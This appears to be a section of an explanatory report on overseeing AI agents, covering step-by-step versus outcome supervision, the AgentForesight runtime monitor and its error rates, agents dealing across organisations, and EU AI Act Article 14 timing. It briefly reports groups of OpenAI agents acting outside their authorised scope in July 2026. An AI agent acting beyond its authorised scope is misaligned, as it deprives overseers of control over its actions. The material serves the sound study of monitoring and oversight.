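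Ought, a research organisation that developed an AI research assistant, argued for checking how a system works as well as what it produces. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed building systems from steps that people can understand and supervising those steps directly. A small step is easier to judge than a finished report. For some work, such as a forecast for the distant future, the result comes too late to help with supervision. A system trained only on results may also learn to produce ones that merely look good.

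Every step can pass review while nobody sees the combined effect. Suppose the office's agent sends one supplier 40 queries in a week. All are polite, correct and within the rules, and a different clerk approves each one. The supplier concludes that the office is looking for excuses not to pay, and stops delivering.

The best evidence for step-by-step checking comes from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) compared a model trained to grade each step of a solution with one trained to grade solutions by their final answers. When each model picked the best of many attempts at a problem, the step-grading model chose a correct answer 78% of the time and the other 72%. But a mathematical solution with a wrong answer normally contains a wrong step, and the 40 letters contain no wrong step, so the result doesn't answer the objection.

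OpenAI's decision to monitor whole sessions of its long-running model supports the other side, although the company published no figures on how often acceptable steps add up to a bad result. In July 2026, groups of OpenAI agents acted outside their authorised scope, so supervision has to cover what agents do together as well as individually.

The disagreement is about whether every bad result includes a step that a reviewer could recognise as bad. A misread digit is such a step, and checking the reading takes less work than tracing a wrong payment back to it. None of the 40 letters looks wrong by itself, so someone has to look at totals. The office could count queries to each supplier and compare its accounts with the suppliers' month-end statements. Those statements come from outside the workflow, so they can expose a mistake that every internal step repeated.

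### An automated monitor

Software can watch more runs than people can. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to monitor a multi-agent run as it happens. After each step, using only the steps so far, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent. The attribution tools described earlier look for the same decisive error, but only after a run has failed.

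The researchers collected 2,272 runs on coding, mathematics and research questions, about half of them failures. For failures that happened naturally, GPT-5.4 located the decisive error. The researchers created the other failures by inserting a mistake into a successful run. They first trained the monitor on pairs of records that differed by one step, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. Then they rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

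On runs kept out of training, AgentForesight identified the exact step in 59.5% of failures and raised a false alarm on 2.4% of successful runs (4 of 169). The published scores imply it missed just over a fifth of the failures completely.

| Monitor | Exact step found in failed runs | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 59.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 43.2% |
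| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 85.8% |

The low false alarm rate is the more useful result. If 24 of 1,000 invoices were wrong and the invented office got the same rates, AgentForesight would catch about 19 of them and raise 23 false alarms, so more than half its alarms would be false. Checking those false alarms would take a clerk just over an hour, compared with 21 hours for the more than 420 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise.

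The office probably wouldn't get the same rates. On a score that combines missed and misplaced errors, AgentForesight did much worse on research questions, where agents search for information (48.7 out of 100), than on coding or mathematics (over 77 on each). Resolving a mismatch is more like the research questions. The agents in the training runs also all used one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and agents built on other models may fail differently.

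Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested their monitor on Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs from the previous section. They report that it identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Those percentages fit 15 out of 26 runs and 16 out of 42, so the two scores may not cover the same runs. If each score leaves out runs in which the model raised no alarm, the real difference could be much smaller.

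Judging a run before it ends can produce false alarms about mistakes that the agents soon correct. In one mathematics run, a checking agent marked a correct answer wrong and corrected itself one step later, but AgentForesight had already raised the alarm. Three of AgentForesight's four false alarms followed this pattern.

An alarm also comes after the step that caused it. That is early enough to keep a misread order number out of a letter, but too late if the step was the payment, so a monitor can't replace approval before an irreversible action. A monitor that reads only the text of a run also can't detect that the agent wrote a 3 where the scan shows an 8. The tests measured where in a run the alarms came, but not whether pausing and correcting the run would have saved it. The researchers advise against using the alarms as an automatic off switch and recommend involving a person where safety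 is at stake.

### Agents from different organisations

All of this assumes that one organisation can see and stop every agent. Suppose Harlow Packaging starts using an agent to answer queries about its bills. The office's agent asks about £282, Harlow's agent offers a credit, and the office's agent accepts. The office can read only its own agent's trace and pause only that agent. If Harlow later says its agent had no authority to offer credits, neither company's records may be enough to settle the matter.

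Reid and colleagues divide such cases by how much governance the agents share. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. When several organisations join a shared platform, they agree on rules, but each loses direct control over part of the system, and their interests may conflict. On the open internet, an agent may deal with unknown agents under no common authority. The less governance the agents share, the less the organisation that deployed an agent can control, and some failures are beyond any single organisation's control. The framework identifies who could act on each possible failure, but it doesn't estimate how common these failures are.

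The office and Harlow could settle much of this in advance with a contract. It could state what each agent may agree to, which records both companies must keep and for how long, and whom to call when an agent has to stop. The office could also treat anything Harlow's agent offers as a proposal until a person at Harlow confirms it. A contract doesn't help when the office can't identify an agent's owner, so the office's own agent should be able to read messages from such an agent but not make commitments in reply.

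### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page explains. The 2024 text, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires that the system enable overseers to interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

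Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable this awareness falls on the company that provides the system, although the design of the work and its setting also cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give the customer's clerk more than 20 seconds to review each case.

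Article 14 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, toys and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

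An agent that reads supplier invoices probably falls outside both groups. If the office used an agent to rank job applicants, then from December 2027 it would need a system that meets Article 14, even if the agent worked in much the same way.
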